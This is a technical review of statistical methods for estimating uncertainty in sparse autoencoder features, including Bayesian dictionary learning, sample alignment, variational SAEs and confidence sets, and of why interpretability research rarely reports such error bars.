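Zhou and colleagues judged their method, BPFA, by image quality. At all three noise levels, it matched or slightly beat K-SVD, a standard algorithm that returns a single dictionary and must be given the noise level. When K-SVD was given a noise level of 30 but the true level was 50, it scored 19.6 decibels (higher is better). BPFA, which estimated the noise level from the image as 48, scored 28.1.

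In a second test, they removed 80% of the pixels and reconstructed the image. They ran the sampler in 64 rounds, adding more patches each time. In theory, they would have expected to need thousands of cycles, but even one per round gave good results. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the sampler has explored the posterior, just as it doesn't show that an SAE's features are repeatable.

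Yang and colleagues measured the features themselves. They generated 1,000 or 2,000 signals with 20 coordinates from a known dictionary of 50 features, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity to the true one exceeded 0.99 in absolute value. These are the average recovery rates over 50 trials, with five active features per signal:

| Signals | Signal-to-noise ratio | Yang and colleagues' Gibbs sampler | BPFA | K-SVD |
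|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 dB | 6% | 12% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 10 dB | 80% | 68% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 20 dB | 98% | 85% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 20 dB | 99% | 88% | 95% |

With strong noise, doubling the data raised the Gibbs sampler's recovery rate from 6% to 80%. A reliable posterior would have been wide with the smaller dataset and much narrower with the larger one. Yang and colleagues didn't check this, because they took the last sample of each run as the estimate and ignored the spread of the others. Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2015), in *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification*, also infer a distribution for every feature and draw one dictionary from these distributions, which they judge by how well it helps classify images.

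None of these tests measures coverage, which is how often a 95% interval contains the true value, so we don't yet know whether posterior intervals for features are reliable. Yang and colleagues' set-up would suit such a check well, since 50 trials with 50 features give 2,500 known directions per condition. For each one, a researcher would find the angle around the estimated direction that contains 95% of the posterior samples, then check whether the true direction falls within it. If only 70% of the true directions did, the posterior would be overconfident.

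### Why averaging the samples fails

Feature k may not be the same feature in every sample, because the order of the features is arbitrary, and so are their signs when the codes can be negative. Its average and spread over all the samples may therefore not give a meaningful estimate and error bar. *A Comparison of Bayesian Inference Techniques for Sparse Factor Analysis* (2021) counts up to 2^K · K! equivalent modes (peaks) in the posterior, which is 48 for three features and a number with nearly 67,000 digits for 16,384.

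Suppose a dictionary has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they swap positions in half of the samples. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), which is neither feature. If the signs also flip, both averages are zero. If a sampler explored the whole posterior, the average for every feature would be useless in this way, however much data there was.

In practice, Gibbs samplers rarely switch labels or signs within a run. To flip a feature's sign, the sampler would have to reverse the feature's direction while its codes stay fixed, and the reversed feature would fit those codes very poorly. Simple averages over samples may therefore work, but only because the sampler doesn't explore the full posterior.

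Relabelling does not change the reconstruction Dz, so researchers can safely average it over samples. This is one reason label switching caused little trouble in image processing.

### Aligning posterior samples

Poworoznek, Ferrari and Dunson (2021), in *Efficiently resolving rotational ambiguity in Bayesian matrix sampling with matching*, correct the labels after sampling. They work with Gaussian factor models, which resemble dictionaries with few features and codes that are Gaussian instead of sparse. As with Gaussian components in ICA, every rotation fits equally well, so the samples also drift through different rotations. Their algorithm, MatchAlign, has three steps:

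1. Rotate every sample with Varimax, a standard method that makes each factor depend strongly on a few variables and weakly on the rest.
2. Choose one sample as a reference, called the pivot. MatchAlign picks the sample with the median condition number (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest), so that the pivot is a typical one.
3. Match the columns of every other sample to the pivot. Starting with the longest column, find the closest remaining column of the pivot or its negative, then reorder and flip the signs accordingly. Each column of the pivot gets only one match.

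In simulations with 5 or 10 factors, Poworoznek and colleagues measured how well the aligned average reproduced the estimated covariance of the data, which doesn't depend on how the factors are labeled. MatchAlign's error was at most 1.33 times that of the best method in six of eight settings. In the other two, which had 5 factors and sparse loadings, it was 2.8 and 3.5 times the best method's. An exact search was usually the most accurate, but it is practical only up to about 10 factors. In a study of 107 chemicals in 4,468 people, MatchAlign aligned the posterior samples of a 25-factor model in 16 seconds.

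A sparse dictionary needs only the matching, because sparsity normally rules out arbitrary rotations. Rotating the features with Varimax would generally make the codes less sparse. If the codes can't be negative, the matching can ignore signs too.

Because the algorithm matches every column, it pairs a feature that is missing from some samples with whatever column is left, and the average then blends unrelated directions. It would be safer to record the similarity of each match and report the share of samples in which the similarity reaches 0.7. This share resembles the reappearance probability, but is computed over posterior samples instead of training runs.

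### Samplers that stay in one solution

A sampler can stay in one of the relabelled modes without harm, since they all describe the same dictionary. Staying in one mode is a problem when the posterior has several modes with different features. Suppose two dictionaries fit equally well, but one feature in the first points 60 degrees away from its closest counterpart in the second, and every direction in between fits much worse. A sampler that starts near the first dictionary might move only a degree or two from it and produce a very narrow interval, even though the full posterior would give each dictionary a probability of one half.

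A variational approximation has the same weakness. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, chosen to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the posterior. The divergence rises sharply when q gives probability to values that the posterior almost rules out. A simple q therefore tends to settle on one mode, because covering two would also put probability in the gap between them.

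It can also be too narrow within that mode. The variational version of Yang and colleagues' method assumes that the dictionary and the codes are independent in the posterior, but changing a feature usually requires changing its codes. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, assuming independence reduces each variance to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 times the correct value, so the error bars are less than half as long as they should be.

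Starting several samplers from different initial values can reveal separate modes, and a researcher could then cluster the results as ICASSO does. But the share of samplers that end in a mode doesn't estimate the mode's posterior probability, because that share depends on how easily samplers reach the mode from their starting points, as it does with SAE training runs.

### How precisely the data can fix a direction

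An idealised example shows how much of the variation in features could come from finite data. Suppose a feature with true direction v is active with size 1 on each of m activation vectors, and we know these codes exactly. Suppose we also know all the other features and have subtracted their contributions. Each of the m residuals is then v plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ in each of the d coordinates.

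The best estimate of the direction is the average of the m residuals. Averaging reduces the noise in each coordinate to ρ/√m, so the squared length of the total error is about dρ²/m. In high dimensions, a random error is nearly perpendicular to v, which gives an expected cosine similarity with the true direction of about

1/√(1 + dρ²/m)

Two estimates from separate data sets have independent errors, so their expected similarity to each other is lower, at about 1/(1 + dρ²/m). For d = 768 and ρ = 0.5:

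| Activations (m) | Similarity to the true direction | Similarity between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 450 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |
| 200,000 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

We can compute the same value from the posterior without knowing v. With the Gaussian prior from BPFA, the expected similarity between a posterior sample and the posterior mean is also 1/√(1 + dρ²/m), so in this ideal case the spread of the samples accurately measures confidence in the feature.

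By these estimates, finite data seem to matter mainly for rare features. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, or 1.8 million times in a billion tokens. For such a feature, the formula gives a similarity of more than 0.9999 to the true direction. Its instability must come from something other than finite data, such as the optimiser or the existence of several equally good dictionaries. The 96 SAEs differ even though they were trained on the same data.

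The noise level of 0.5 is probably too high for a typical feature. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAE explained 89% of the variance with 64 active features. If these features contribute equally and are roughly perpendicular, each accounts for about 1.4% of the variance. The unexplained 11% is about 7.9 times that, which corresponds to ρ = 0.1. At that level, even 100 activations give a similarity of 0.96. A value of 0.5 describes a weak feature, with activations about a fifth of the average size.

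The other assumptions are optimistic:

- **The codes are known.** In reality, the algorithm has to discover which tokens activate the feature while it learns the direction. A feature that fires on 0.1% of 5 million tokens has 5,000 activations, enough for a similarity of 0.98 even with ρ = 0.5. Yet Ghosh and colleagues' 5-million-token SAEs for Pythia 160M shared only 2% to 24% of their features with the reference SAE. Some of this gap may be due to short training, but much of it probably comes from the codes.
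- **The noise is independent.** Tokens from the same document are correlated, so 100 activations from five documents are worth far fewer than 100 independent ones.
- **The error averages out.** Suppose the dictionary lacks a second feature, perpendicular to v, that is active with the same strength on 30% of the same tokens. The average then approaches v plus 0.3 times the missing direction. The similarity levels off at 0.96, however large m becomes.

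### The cost at the scale of a sparse autoencoder

Zhou and colleagues fitted up to 256 features to 62,001 patches of their photograph, each with 64 pixels. The main GPT-2 setting has 16,384 features and a billion activation vectors, each with 768 entries. If the work in each Gibbs cycle is proportional to all three numbers, a cycle in the GPT-2 setting takes about 12 million times as much work.

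Yang and colleagues ran 300 cycles. The same number on the GPT-2 data would require processing 300 billion tokens, about three times as many as for all 96 SAEs together. The sampler would also have to store the current codes, and it normally updates the 16,384 switches for each token one after another, which makes poor use of a GPU. After all 300 cycles, it might still be in a single solution. Alignment would take much less computation. Matching 1,000 dictionaries of this size takes about 400 trillion operations by Poworoznek and colleagues' formula, which is little work for a GPU if the implementation is efficient.

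Zhou and colleagues note that a Bayesian analysis can process data in batches, using the posterior from one batch as the prior for the next. This avoids repeated passes over the data but requires a compact description of the posterior. A Gaussian around each feature would be compact enough, but it would again describe only one solution.

Langevin sampling is another option, because it needs only gradients, which SAE training already computes. For the codes, each step is

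z ← z − η∇E + √(2η) ξ

where η is a small step size and ξ is random Gaussian noise. The gradient pulls z towards more probable values while the noise keeps it moving. With small steps and enough time, the share of time that z spends in each region approaches the region's posterior probability.

Fang and colleagues sample only the codes in this way. They update the dictionary D more slowly, averaging over the sampled codes, and end with a single maximum-likelihood estimate, so the method gives no error bars for D. Adding noise to the updates of D would in principle sample the dictionary too. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that this type of sampling can be slow to reach equilibrium, and moving between separate solutions would be slower still. Their largest experiment on natural images in a fixed setting used 8 × 8 patches and 256 features. They hope eventually to run the method on analogue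 circuits whose natural noise would drive the sampling.

The cheapest approximation keeps the codes from an SAE that has already been trained. With the codes fixed, the posterior of D is Gaussian. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the whole dictionary at once, and with the BPFA prior on features, the covariance of each row of D is

A = (ZZᵀ/σ² + dI)⁻¹

where Z contains the codes of all features on all tokens. The k-th diagonal entry of A is the variance of each coordinate of feature k. For 16,384 features, ZZᵀ takes up about 1 gigabyte, and a single pass over the data is enough to compute it.

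This formula, unlike the idealised example, accounts for features that fire together. If the activations of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.95 across tokens, the variance of each is about ten times as large as if they fired separately, because it is harder to infer from the data how to divide their joint contribution. If they always fire together in the same proportion, only the prior limits the variance.

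The resulting error bars are probably too short because they are calculated as if the SAE's codes were correct and cover only one solution. A researcher could test how much this matters by training two SAEs from the same initial weights on different documents. If the two sets of features differ far more than the error bars predict, most of the uncertainty comes from the codes or the optimiser.

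## Variational sparse autoencoders: uncertainty about which features are active

Both the codes and the directions of an SAE are uncertain. If a token's activation vector lies halfway between the directions for "legal text" and "formal text", we can't tell from the vector which feature is active, even if both directions are exactly right. Conversely, if training had tilted the "legal text" direction slightly, the encoder might still activate that feature on all the right tokens.

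A variational SAE addresses only the uncertainty about which features are active. Its encoder gives a probability distribution over the codes for each token, but its decoder is still a single matrix D. Bayesian dictionary learning also gives a posterior over the directions.

### Adding noise before TopK

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, combined a TopK SAE with a variational autoencoder. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each feature i a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i, and draws the code at random:

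z_i = μ_i + σ_i ε_i, with ε_i ~ N(0, 1)

Training can adjust μ_i and σ_i by gradient descent because the randomness comes from ε_i, which doesn't depend on the encoder's weights. TopK then keeps the k largest noisy codes, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them. The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (β/2) Σ (μ_i² + σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i²)

The sum is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the prior, which is a standard Gaussian for every feature. The weight β sets how strongly training pulls the codes towards this prior. Without that pull, the encoder could remove almost all the noise by shrinking every σ_i towards zero.

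Baker and Li simplify the model by fixing every σ_i at 1. Then σ_i² − 1 − log σ_i² is zero, and only (β/2) Σ μ_i² remains, which is an ordinary penalty on the squared pre-activations (the encoder's outputs before TopK). The penalty applies to all features, including those that TopK doesn't select.

Fixing σ_i also gives every feature the same uncertainty on every token, whether the token is ambiguous or clear. The chance that TopK selects a feature still varies, but for a given token it depends only on how far the feature's mean lies above or below the cutoff. An ordinary SAE's pre-activations already contain that information. A learned σ_i could add information only if it were larger where the codes are less accurate, and Baker and Li don't report testing this.

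The Gaussian prior doesn't make the codes sparse either, since a draw from it is almost never exactly zero. Baker and Li first tried the variational method without TopK and found that the divergence term was too weak to produce sparse codes.

### Reconstruction, interpretability and dead features

Baker and Li mainly wanted to make features easier to interpret, rather than to measure uncertainty. They expected the noise to turn each feature from a point into a small region, which would push the features apart. They trained variational and ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 0 of Pythia 70M, using the TinyStories collection of simple stories. The dictionaries had 2,048 features, and k ranged from 64 to 512.

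The ordinary SAE preserved the language model's predictions better at every k. It also explained slightly more of the variance, except at k = 256, where the two were equal. Inspecting individual features showed no large difference in interpretability.

The variational SAE did better than the ordinary SAE on two SAEBench tests: removing a spurious correlation, and changing one concept without affecting others. In the second test, the ordinary SAE had larger intended effects but also larger side effects. Baker and Li take these results as evidence that the variational SAE's features are more independent. A simpler explanation is that it has fewer working features. Each concept may therefore be spread over fewer features, so that removing a fixed number of them eliminates more of the concept.

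Many of the variational SAE's features were dead. Baker and Li attribute this to the penalty, which keeps pushing unselected features towards zero while the reconstruction error does nothing to push them back. The number of dead features is unclear. Their histograms contain 1,227 entries for the variational SAE and 6,970 for the ordinary one, or 82% fewer for the variational SAE, but 6,970 is more than three times the stated dictionary size. In another analysis, both SAEs' features form ten clusters of similar sizes, which is hard to reconcile with such a large difference.

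The paper also draws conflicting conclusions. Its abstract says that the variational method doesn't improve the organisation or interpretability of features, while its final section says that the results confirm the original hypothesis. The second conclusion relies partly on t-SNE maps, which project the features into two dimensions and don't reliably preserve the distances between them.

### Encoding the same token twice

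Because the noise is random, encoding the same token twice can select two different sets of features. An idealised calculation shows how much they would differ. Suppose a dictionary has 2,048 features and k = 64. On one token, 64 features have the same mean m and all the others have a mean of zero. With σ = 1, the expected results are:

| Mean m of the 64 features | Selected features that belong to the 64 | Selected features that are selected again | Σ μ²/2 |
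|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| 2 | 46% | 22% | 128 |
| 3 | 73% | 54% | 288 |
| 4 | 90% | 81% | 512 |
| 5 | 97% | 94% | 800 |

A fairly repeatable selection of features requires means of 4 or 5, but the penalty grows with the square of the mean. If β is large, training favours small means, so noise determines much of the selection. Low agreement between two encodings of a token wouldn't show that the token is ambiguous, because the researcher chose the amount of noise. Switching the noise off after training makes the selection repeatable, but the model then no longer provides a measure of uncertainty.

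### Giving each feature a probability of being zero

A spike-and-slab distribution represents the uncertainty about whether a feature is active directly. It puts some of the probability exactly at zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over a range of values (the slab). Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to recover hidden quantities from incomplete measurements, such as a clean image from a damaged one. For each code, the encoder gives a mean, a standard deviation and an activation probability ω_i:

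z_i = 0 with probability 1 − ω_i

z_i ~ N(μ_i, σ_i²) with probability ω_i

Zhou and colleagues' BPFA uses the same split into switches and weights, but here a neural network predicts, in a single pass, the probability that each switch is on.

The split distinguishes cases that a Gaussian code cannot. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being active, and its activation is close to 2 if it is. The mean and standard deviation of its activation are then both about 1. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would make 1 the most likely activation, although the activation is almost certainly either 0 or near 2.

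The divergence term also changes. If ρ is the prior probability that a feature is active, each feature contributes

(ω/2)(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²) + ω log(ω/ρ) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − ρ))

The first part is the Gaussian penalty multiplied by ω, so a feature that is certainly off has no penalty on its mean. In Baker and Li's model, the full penalty would apply. The other two parts favor sparsity. With ρ = 0.05, the total penalty is 0.05 for a feature that is certainly off, and 3.0 plus the Gaussian penalty on its mean and variance for one that is certainly on. Training is harder, however, because an on/off switch has no useful gradient.

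Solomon and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits from which they had deleted ten random patches. One autoencoder encodes the damaged image and another encodes the clean one. A third network predicts the means, standard deviations and activation probabilities of the clean image's codes from those of the damaged image. On average, 39 of the 784 codes were active, but only 11.5 were active in all 30 samples drawn for the same image. This criterion is strict, since a code with an activation probability of 0.9 would meet it only 4% of the time.

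The spread of the 30 reconstructions partly predicted their errors. Across images, its correlation with the error was between 0.55 and 0.67 for the three variational methods. The variance was also about five times as high in the deleted patches as elsewhere. But a model without sparse codes did about as well on this measure, so the spike-and-slab codes don't explain the result.

The spread was much too small, though. The average variance per pixel ranged from about 0.005 to 0.03, while the squared error reached 0.16. Solomon and colleagues describe the uncertainty estimates as an order of magnitude smaller than the errors. If the samples came from the correct posterior, the variance and squared error would be about equal on average.

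This test checks the pixels, so it doesn't show whether the activation probabilities are right. If they are, about 80% of codes with ω = 0.8 should be active, but checking this requires data with known codes. The training objective can also distort the probabilities. It has an optional penalty on ω(1 − ω), which is largest at ω = 0.5, so the penalty pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. Solomon and colleagues say they don't aim for calibrated uncertainty.

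The experiments also use a fixed decoder, so the samples don't include uncertainty about what each code represents. An SAE with a spike-and-slab encoder would have the same limitation. It might assign a 90% probability to a feature being active on a token, even if a second training run would replace that feature with two others.

### Why a known dictionary gives overconfident answers

The two kinds of uncertainty interact when several features point in nearly the same direction. *Honest Physical-Support Inference after Latent Dictionary Learning* (Peng, 2026) studies this case. A researcher learns a dictionary from N training signals whose codes are unknown, then takes T noisy measurements of one new signal and asks which features are active in it.

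Suppose three features point in similar directions, like the legs of a narrow tripod. Rotating them slightly around their shared axis gives a different dictionary that might fit the training signals almost equally well. Measurements of a new signal may clearly favour features 1 and 2 under either dictionary, but those labels refer to different directions in each. If the researcher keeps only one dictionary, the answer "features 1 and 2" looks precise, although the data show only that something in this group of directions is active.

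Let s be the distance between neighbouring features in such a group. If the dictionary were known, telling the features apart would require Tβ²s²/σ² to be large, where β is the smallest activation and σ is the measurement noise. Learning how the group is turned requires Ns⁶ to be large. Leaving out unknown constants and setting β = σ, the required numbers grow as follows:

| Distance s | Cosine similarity | Measurements of the new signal (1/s²) | Training signals (1/s⁶) |
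|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 6 | 244 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The sixth power arises because turning the group barely changes the training data. In Peng's balanced case, the average products of pairs of coordinates don't change. The first effect on the data's distribution has size s³, and the information grows with the square of that effect, which gives s⁶. Even this effect appears only when some signals have just some of the features active, since features that always fire together can't be separated using the data.

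Measuring the new signal more often doesn't always help determine the feature directions. If two features in the group are equally active, a change in their activations can exactly offset a certain rotation of the group. The signal then stays the same, so only more training data can determine the directions. Unequal activations can break this symmetry.

### A confidence set that keeps every compatible dictionary

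Peng's solution is to carry all the plausible dictionaries through to the final answer:

1. Estimate the second and fourth moments of the training data (averages of products of two and four coordinates), with error limits. Keep every dictionary whose predicted moments fall within these limits.
2. Average the measurements of the new signal and draw a ball around the result that contains the true signal with a chosen probability.
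3. For every remaining dictionary and every allowed set of active features, check whether some permitted activations give a signal inside the ball.
4. Replace the feature labels with the directions they stand for, and report every set of directions that survives.

If the surviving explanations are nearly the same, the researcher can name the active directions. If they differ only in which members of the group they use, the researcher can report that the group is active but not which members are. If explanations outside the group also survive, the researcher can't be sure that even the group is active.

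With 95% limits in steps 1 and 2, the final set contains the true answer at least 90.25% of the time. The method needs no correction for the number of dictionaries or feature sets, because the guarantee requires only that the true combination is kept. Peng also proves that, once the new signal's measurements determine which labels are active, no method with valid coverage can give substantially narrower sets in the worst case.

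*Physical-Support Confidence Sets for Highly Coherent Dictionaries* (Peng, 2026) tests the idea on synthetic data with a list of 216 candidate explanations. In all five relevant cases, a standard method that picks one explanation located a group of similar sources more precisely than was justified. It also declared a weak source absent each time, although the full list left this open. With only five cases, the true error rate could be as low as 48%, but the results show that the problem can occur.

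Peng also reduces the computation by checking only candidates that could still change the report. In a second experiment with 54 reports, this method checked a median of 21% of the candidates and never gave a finer answer than the full list supported. Its statistical guarantee applies only if the true explanation is on the list.

### The distance to a real dictionary

The theory covers one group of similar features and one separate feature, in a fixed number of dimensions. The researcher must know in advance which features belong to the group and how far apart they are. The theory also assumes that active features have positive activations within known limits, and that the training codes follow a simple random model in which every feature is equally likely to be active.

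Even the first step would be difficult for the main GPT-2 dictionary, because the fourth moments of 768 coordinates contain about 15 billion distinct numbers. For each remaining dictionary, the third step would have to consider every possible choice of 64 active features from 16,384, and the number of choices has 181 digits. Peng doesn't offer a practical algorithm for high dimensions.

Repeated measurement also has no direct equivalent in a language model, which normally produces the same activation vector each time it processes the same text. The part an SAE fails to reconstruct isn't random noise that would average out.

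The sixth-power rule may still help predict where limited data will be a problem. With a billion training tokens and s = 0.1, Ns⁶ is 1,000, so finite data should matter little for common features. For a group that fires on one token in 100,000, only about 10,000 tokens are informative. If N counts only those, Ns⁶ is 0.01, which is far too low to determine the individual directions.

Researchers could imitate the approach by encoding a token with several independently trained SAEs and naming a single feature only if every SAE activates a close match to it. If the SAEs activate different features in the same subspace, researchers would report only the subspace. This would avoid some overprecise claims, but it wouldn't have Peng's guarantee, because all the SAEs could miss the true dictionary. Peng warns that bootstrap variation around one chosen dictionary wouldn't provide the guarantee either.

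## The methods compared, and why interpretability has rarely used them

Peng's confidence sets are the most careful treatment of the problem, but nobody can yet compute them for a real dictionary. The other methods are more practical, but each has a drawback. The table compares six of them on the four requirements for a confidence measure and lists the computation each needs for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

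| Method | Applies to a single feature | Variation it covers | Tested on known answers | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICASSO clustering | Yes, through the feature's cluster | Initial values, data or both | No, and no null distribution | Low for ICA; full clustering is impractical for SAEs |
| Reappearance count | Yes | Initial weights; also data if each run gets its own text | Partly | Dozens of training runs |
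| Stability selection, frozen dictionary | Yes, for its relation to a label | The labelled examples | Proven bound, checked on genetic data | One pass and about 100 regressions |
| Stability selection, retrained dictionary | Yes, with a separately trained anchor | Initial weights and text | Proven bound, untried on SAEs | About 100 half-sized training runs |
| Posterior over directions | Yes, after alignment | Finite data; other solutions only if the sampler reaches them | Recovery yes, interval coverage no | One pass with fixed codes; full sampling costs more than 96 SAEs |
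| Variational SAE | Only whether it is active on a token | The codes, for one fixed dictionary | Only on image errors, where the spread was far too small | About one training run |

Some of these entries are debatable. The "yes" for ICASSO assumes that the researcher also reports how many runs contributed to the cluster. The "yes" for a frozen dictionary applies to the claim that the feature helps predict a label, but not to the claim that the network has this feature. The version of the posterior that is feasible to compute doesn't account for errors in the codes.

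The "partly" for reappearance counts is the hardest entry to settle. Gerasimov and colleagues tested their count on a small synthetic model and an untrained network. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) offer broader evidence in *Beyond SAEs*. They generated data from known dictionaries of 3,072 to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time, and varied how much the features differed in frequency. Across the 16 resulting settings, they trained several kinds of SAE from three seeds each. The average similarity between runs correlated at 0.90 with the average similarity to the true features.

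This correlation supports using agreement between runs to rank methods. It is weaker evidence for trusting a count of how often one feature reappears, because each data point averages a whole dictionary. The settings also ranged from almost perfect recovery to almost complete failure, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A direct test would record how often each learned feature reappears and whether it has a true counterpart, then check what share of the features with, say, nine matches out of ten are real.

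### How rarely researchers use these methods

No published study seems to have applied ICASSO, stability selection or a posterior over the dictionary to SAE features. Keyword searches of preprints for each found only closely related work, though they could easily have missed a study that describes the same idea in other words.

The closest precedent for stability selection is *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021), which applies the method to features learned by deep networks and predates the use of SAEs on language models. For the posterior, *Fully Bayesian Autoencoders with Latent Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2023) describes an autoencoder that samples both the codes and the decoder's parameters, using a gradient-based sampler related to the Langevin method. The autoencoder is designed for better predictions and reliable uncertainty estimates, not for interpreting another network.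 "Sparse" in the paper's title refers to a way of approximating Gaussian processes, so the codes are not sparse as they are in an SAE.

ICASSO has been applied closer to language models, in the studies of word embeddings and text embeddings, but only together with ICA. Liu and Han attribute the rarity of ICA in this field to convergence problems in standard implementations and a lack of systematic tests of the components. ICASSO involves running ICA repeatedly, for example 15 times, so researchers who have given up on ICA have no reason to consider it.

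Error bars can also go unused when a method supplies them, as happened with the image dictionaries of Akhtar and colleagues.

The omission extends beyond SAEs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that researchers across the field often report explanations without estimating their uncertainty or checking how small changes affect them.

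### What papers report instead

When researchers do check an SAE's stability, they usually train three to five SAEs from different seeds, match the features and report an average. Two recent studies that did this got opposite results.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used very small SAEs to sort the steps in a language model's written reasoning into categories. One SAE had 15 features and worked on activations averaged over sentences. They trained it with five seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. On average, 14 of the 15 features (93.3%) matched at the 0.7 threshold, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886. They attribute the high overlap partly to the small dictionary, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller dictionaries.

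The average doesn't show which categories a reader can trust. If the same feature failed in all ten comparisons, the other 14 would be reliable and that one would be a product of chance. If the failures were spread evenly, every category would be slightly doubtful. The data needed to distinguish these cases already exist. This SAE would also be small enough to analyze with ICASSO.

In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar (2026) studied physics-informed networks, which learn to solve a differential equation because the equation is part of their training loss. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs with 512 features for each network. The mean similarity between matched features was only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of the features had a similarity above 0.7.

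This is close to what chance would produce. The networks have 128 activations, and among 512 random directions in 128 dimensions, the nearest to a given direction typically has a similarity of about 0.26. If the features mostly occupied 70 of the 128 dimensions, random directions within those 70 would reach about 0.35. The paper gives no such baseline for its matching, although it compares other results with random permutations.

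### Cost and size

Nobody has surveyed interpretability researchers about why they don't use these methods. Several obstacles are well documented, but any claim that they explain the neglect is an inference.

The compute needed for training is the best-documented obstacle to using these methods. Liu and Han summarise the figures for Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It contains hundreds of SAEs with tens of millions of features, and each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Repeating the whole collection five times would therefore take more compute than GPT-3 did. Choi and colleagues also say they kept to fairly small models because comparing methods over many settings and seeds takes a lot of compute.

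Limited compute can't explain every case where runs weren't repeated, though. A group that can't retrain a whole collection of SAEs could still retrain one of them several times. If the collection had 400 SAEs that each took the same compute to train, 20 extra runs of one SAE would add 5% to the total.

Small SAEs take much less compute to train. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that introduced the technique to language models, reports that a training run on 5 to 50 million activation vectors took less than an hour on a single GPU. Patil and colleagues' entire study, which included 54 SAEs, took 1.2 hours on one GPU, or at most 80 seconds per SAE on average. They used three seeds, but at that rate 96 seeds for one network would have taken about two hours.

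The size of the dictionaries is a less convincing reason. ICASSO's full table of similarities would be enormous for 96 large SAEs, but the claim that this keeps researchers from clustering is an inference, and they do cluster features for other purposes. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) groups the features within single dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to find concepts that need more than one dimension. It uses both a simple pruning rule based on similarity and spectral clustering, which groups points by their links in a similarity graph.

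Choi and colleagues compared clusters between runs. They divided each dictionary for the image model CLIP into clusters by direction, matched the cluster centres of two runs, and scaled the agreement so that 1 matches the result of clustering the same dictionary twice. Dictionaries trained with their own method, which is designed to produce consistent features, scored 1 with 192 features per cluster, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with 3. Larger clusters were thus more reproducible, which fits the evidence that a subspace can reappear when its features do not. ICASSO would need even finer clusters, one for each feature.

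### No known truth, and benchmarks that score one dictionary

One obstacle is that the true concepts are unknown. Nelson and colleagues write that without access to these concepts, researchers can't evaluate whether an SAE has recovered them.

Synthetic data help only if they resemble real activations. In Choi and colleagues' tests with equally frequent features, the average similarity between a TopK SAE's features and the true ones depended strongly on the number of true features:

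| True features | Similarity to the true features |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

Random directions would score about 0.14 in the last row. A measure that worked well on 3,072 features could be useless on 12,288, and nobody knows which row is most like a language model. But the lack of a known true dictionary is also a reason to repeat runs. Nelson and colleagues use agreement between runs because researchers can measure it on real data without assuming how the data arose. They also point out that if the runs disagree, they must recover any true dictionary poorly.

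The usual benchmarks may also have discouraged error bars. They score one trained dictionary at a time, for example by how well it reconstructs activations or how well a single feature detects a concept. Nelson and colleagues add that most SAE research has aimed at better reconstruction for a given sparsity. This focus plausibly kept researchers from reporting uncertainty, though this is an inference based on how little such scores change when dictionaries are unstable.

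Choi and colleagues measured how well the best single feature for each of 113 yes-or-no questions about texts predicted the answers. All seven methods scored between 0.67 and 0.75 on the two language models, where 0.5 is guessing, and the standard deviation across seeds rounded to zero. Each run may use a different feature for the same question and still get the same score. Ghosh and colleagues found that reconstruction scores are similarly insensitive to which features a run learns.

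### The view that a dictionary only has to be useful

Some researchers may not report uncertainty because they don't think it matters for their purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues, who recommend SAEs for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand, state this view most strongly.

One example is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on the headlines' embeddings, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. They treat a description such as "mentions a protest" as a hypothesis, which they test by labeling directly which headlines mention a protest and checking whether those get more clicks. This test doesn't need the SAE, and it will expose an unreliable feature, such as one that missed many headlines about protests.

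The argument is sound only for hypotheses that the SAE proposes and that the researchers test on fresh data. Suppose the best explanation of clicks corresponds to a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.4. Six out of ten researchers would train an SAE without that feature, and they wouldn't discover the omission by testing the features they had. Researchers therefore need repeated runs to support a claim that the data contain no further important concepts, even if each reported concept has passed its test.

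The argument also doesn't cover every use of features. Peng, Movva and colleagues themselves say that unreliable features directly harm both the detection of known concepts and steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a feature to its activations. Labelling headlines can't show that a network treats a concept as a single unit. Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for uses such as steering and overseeing models.

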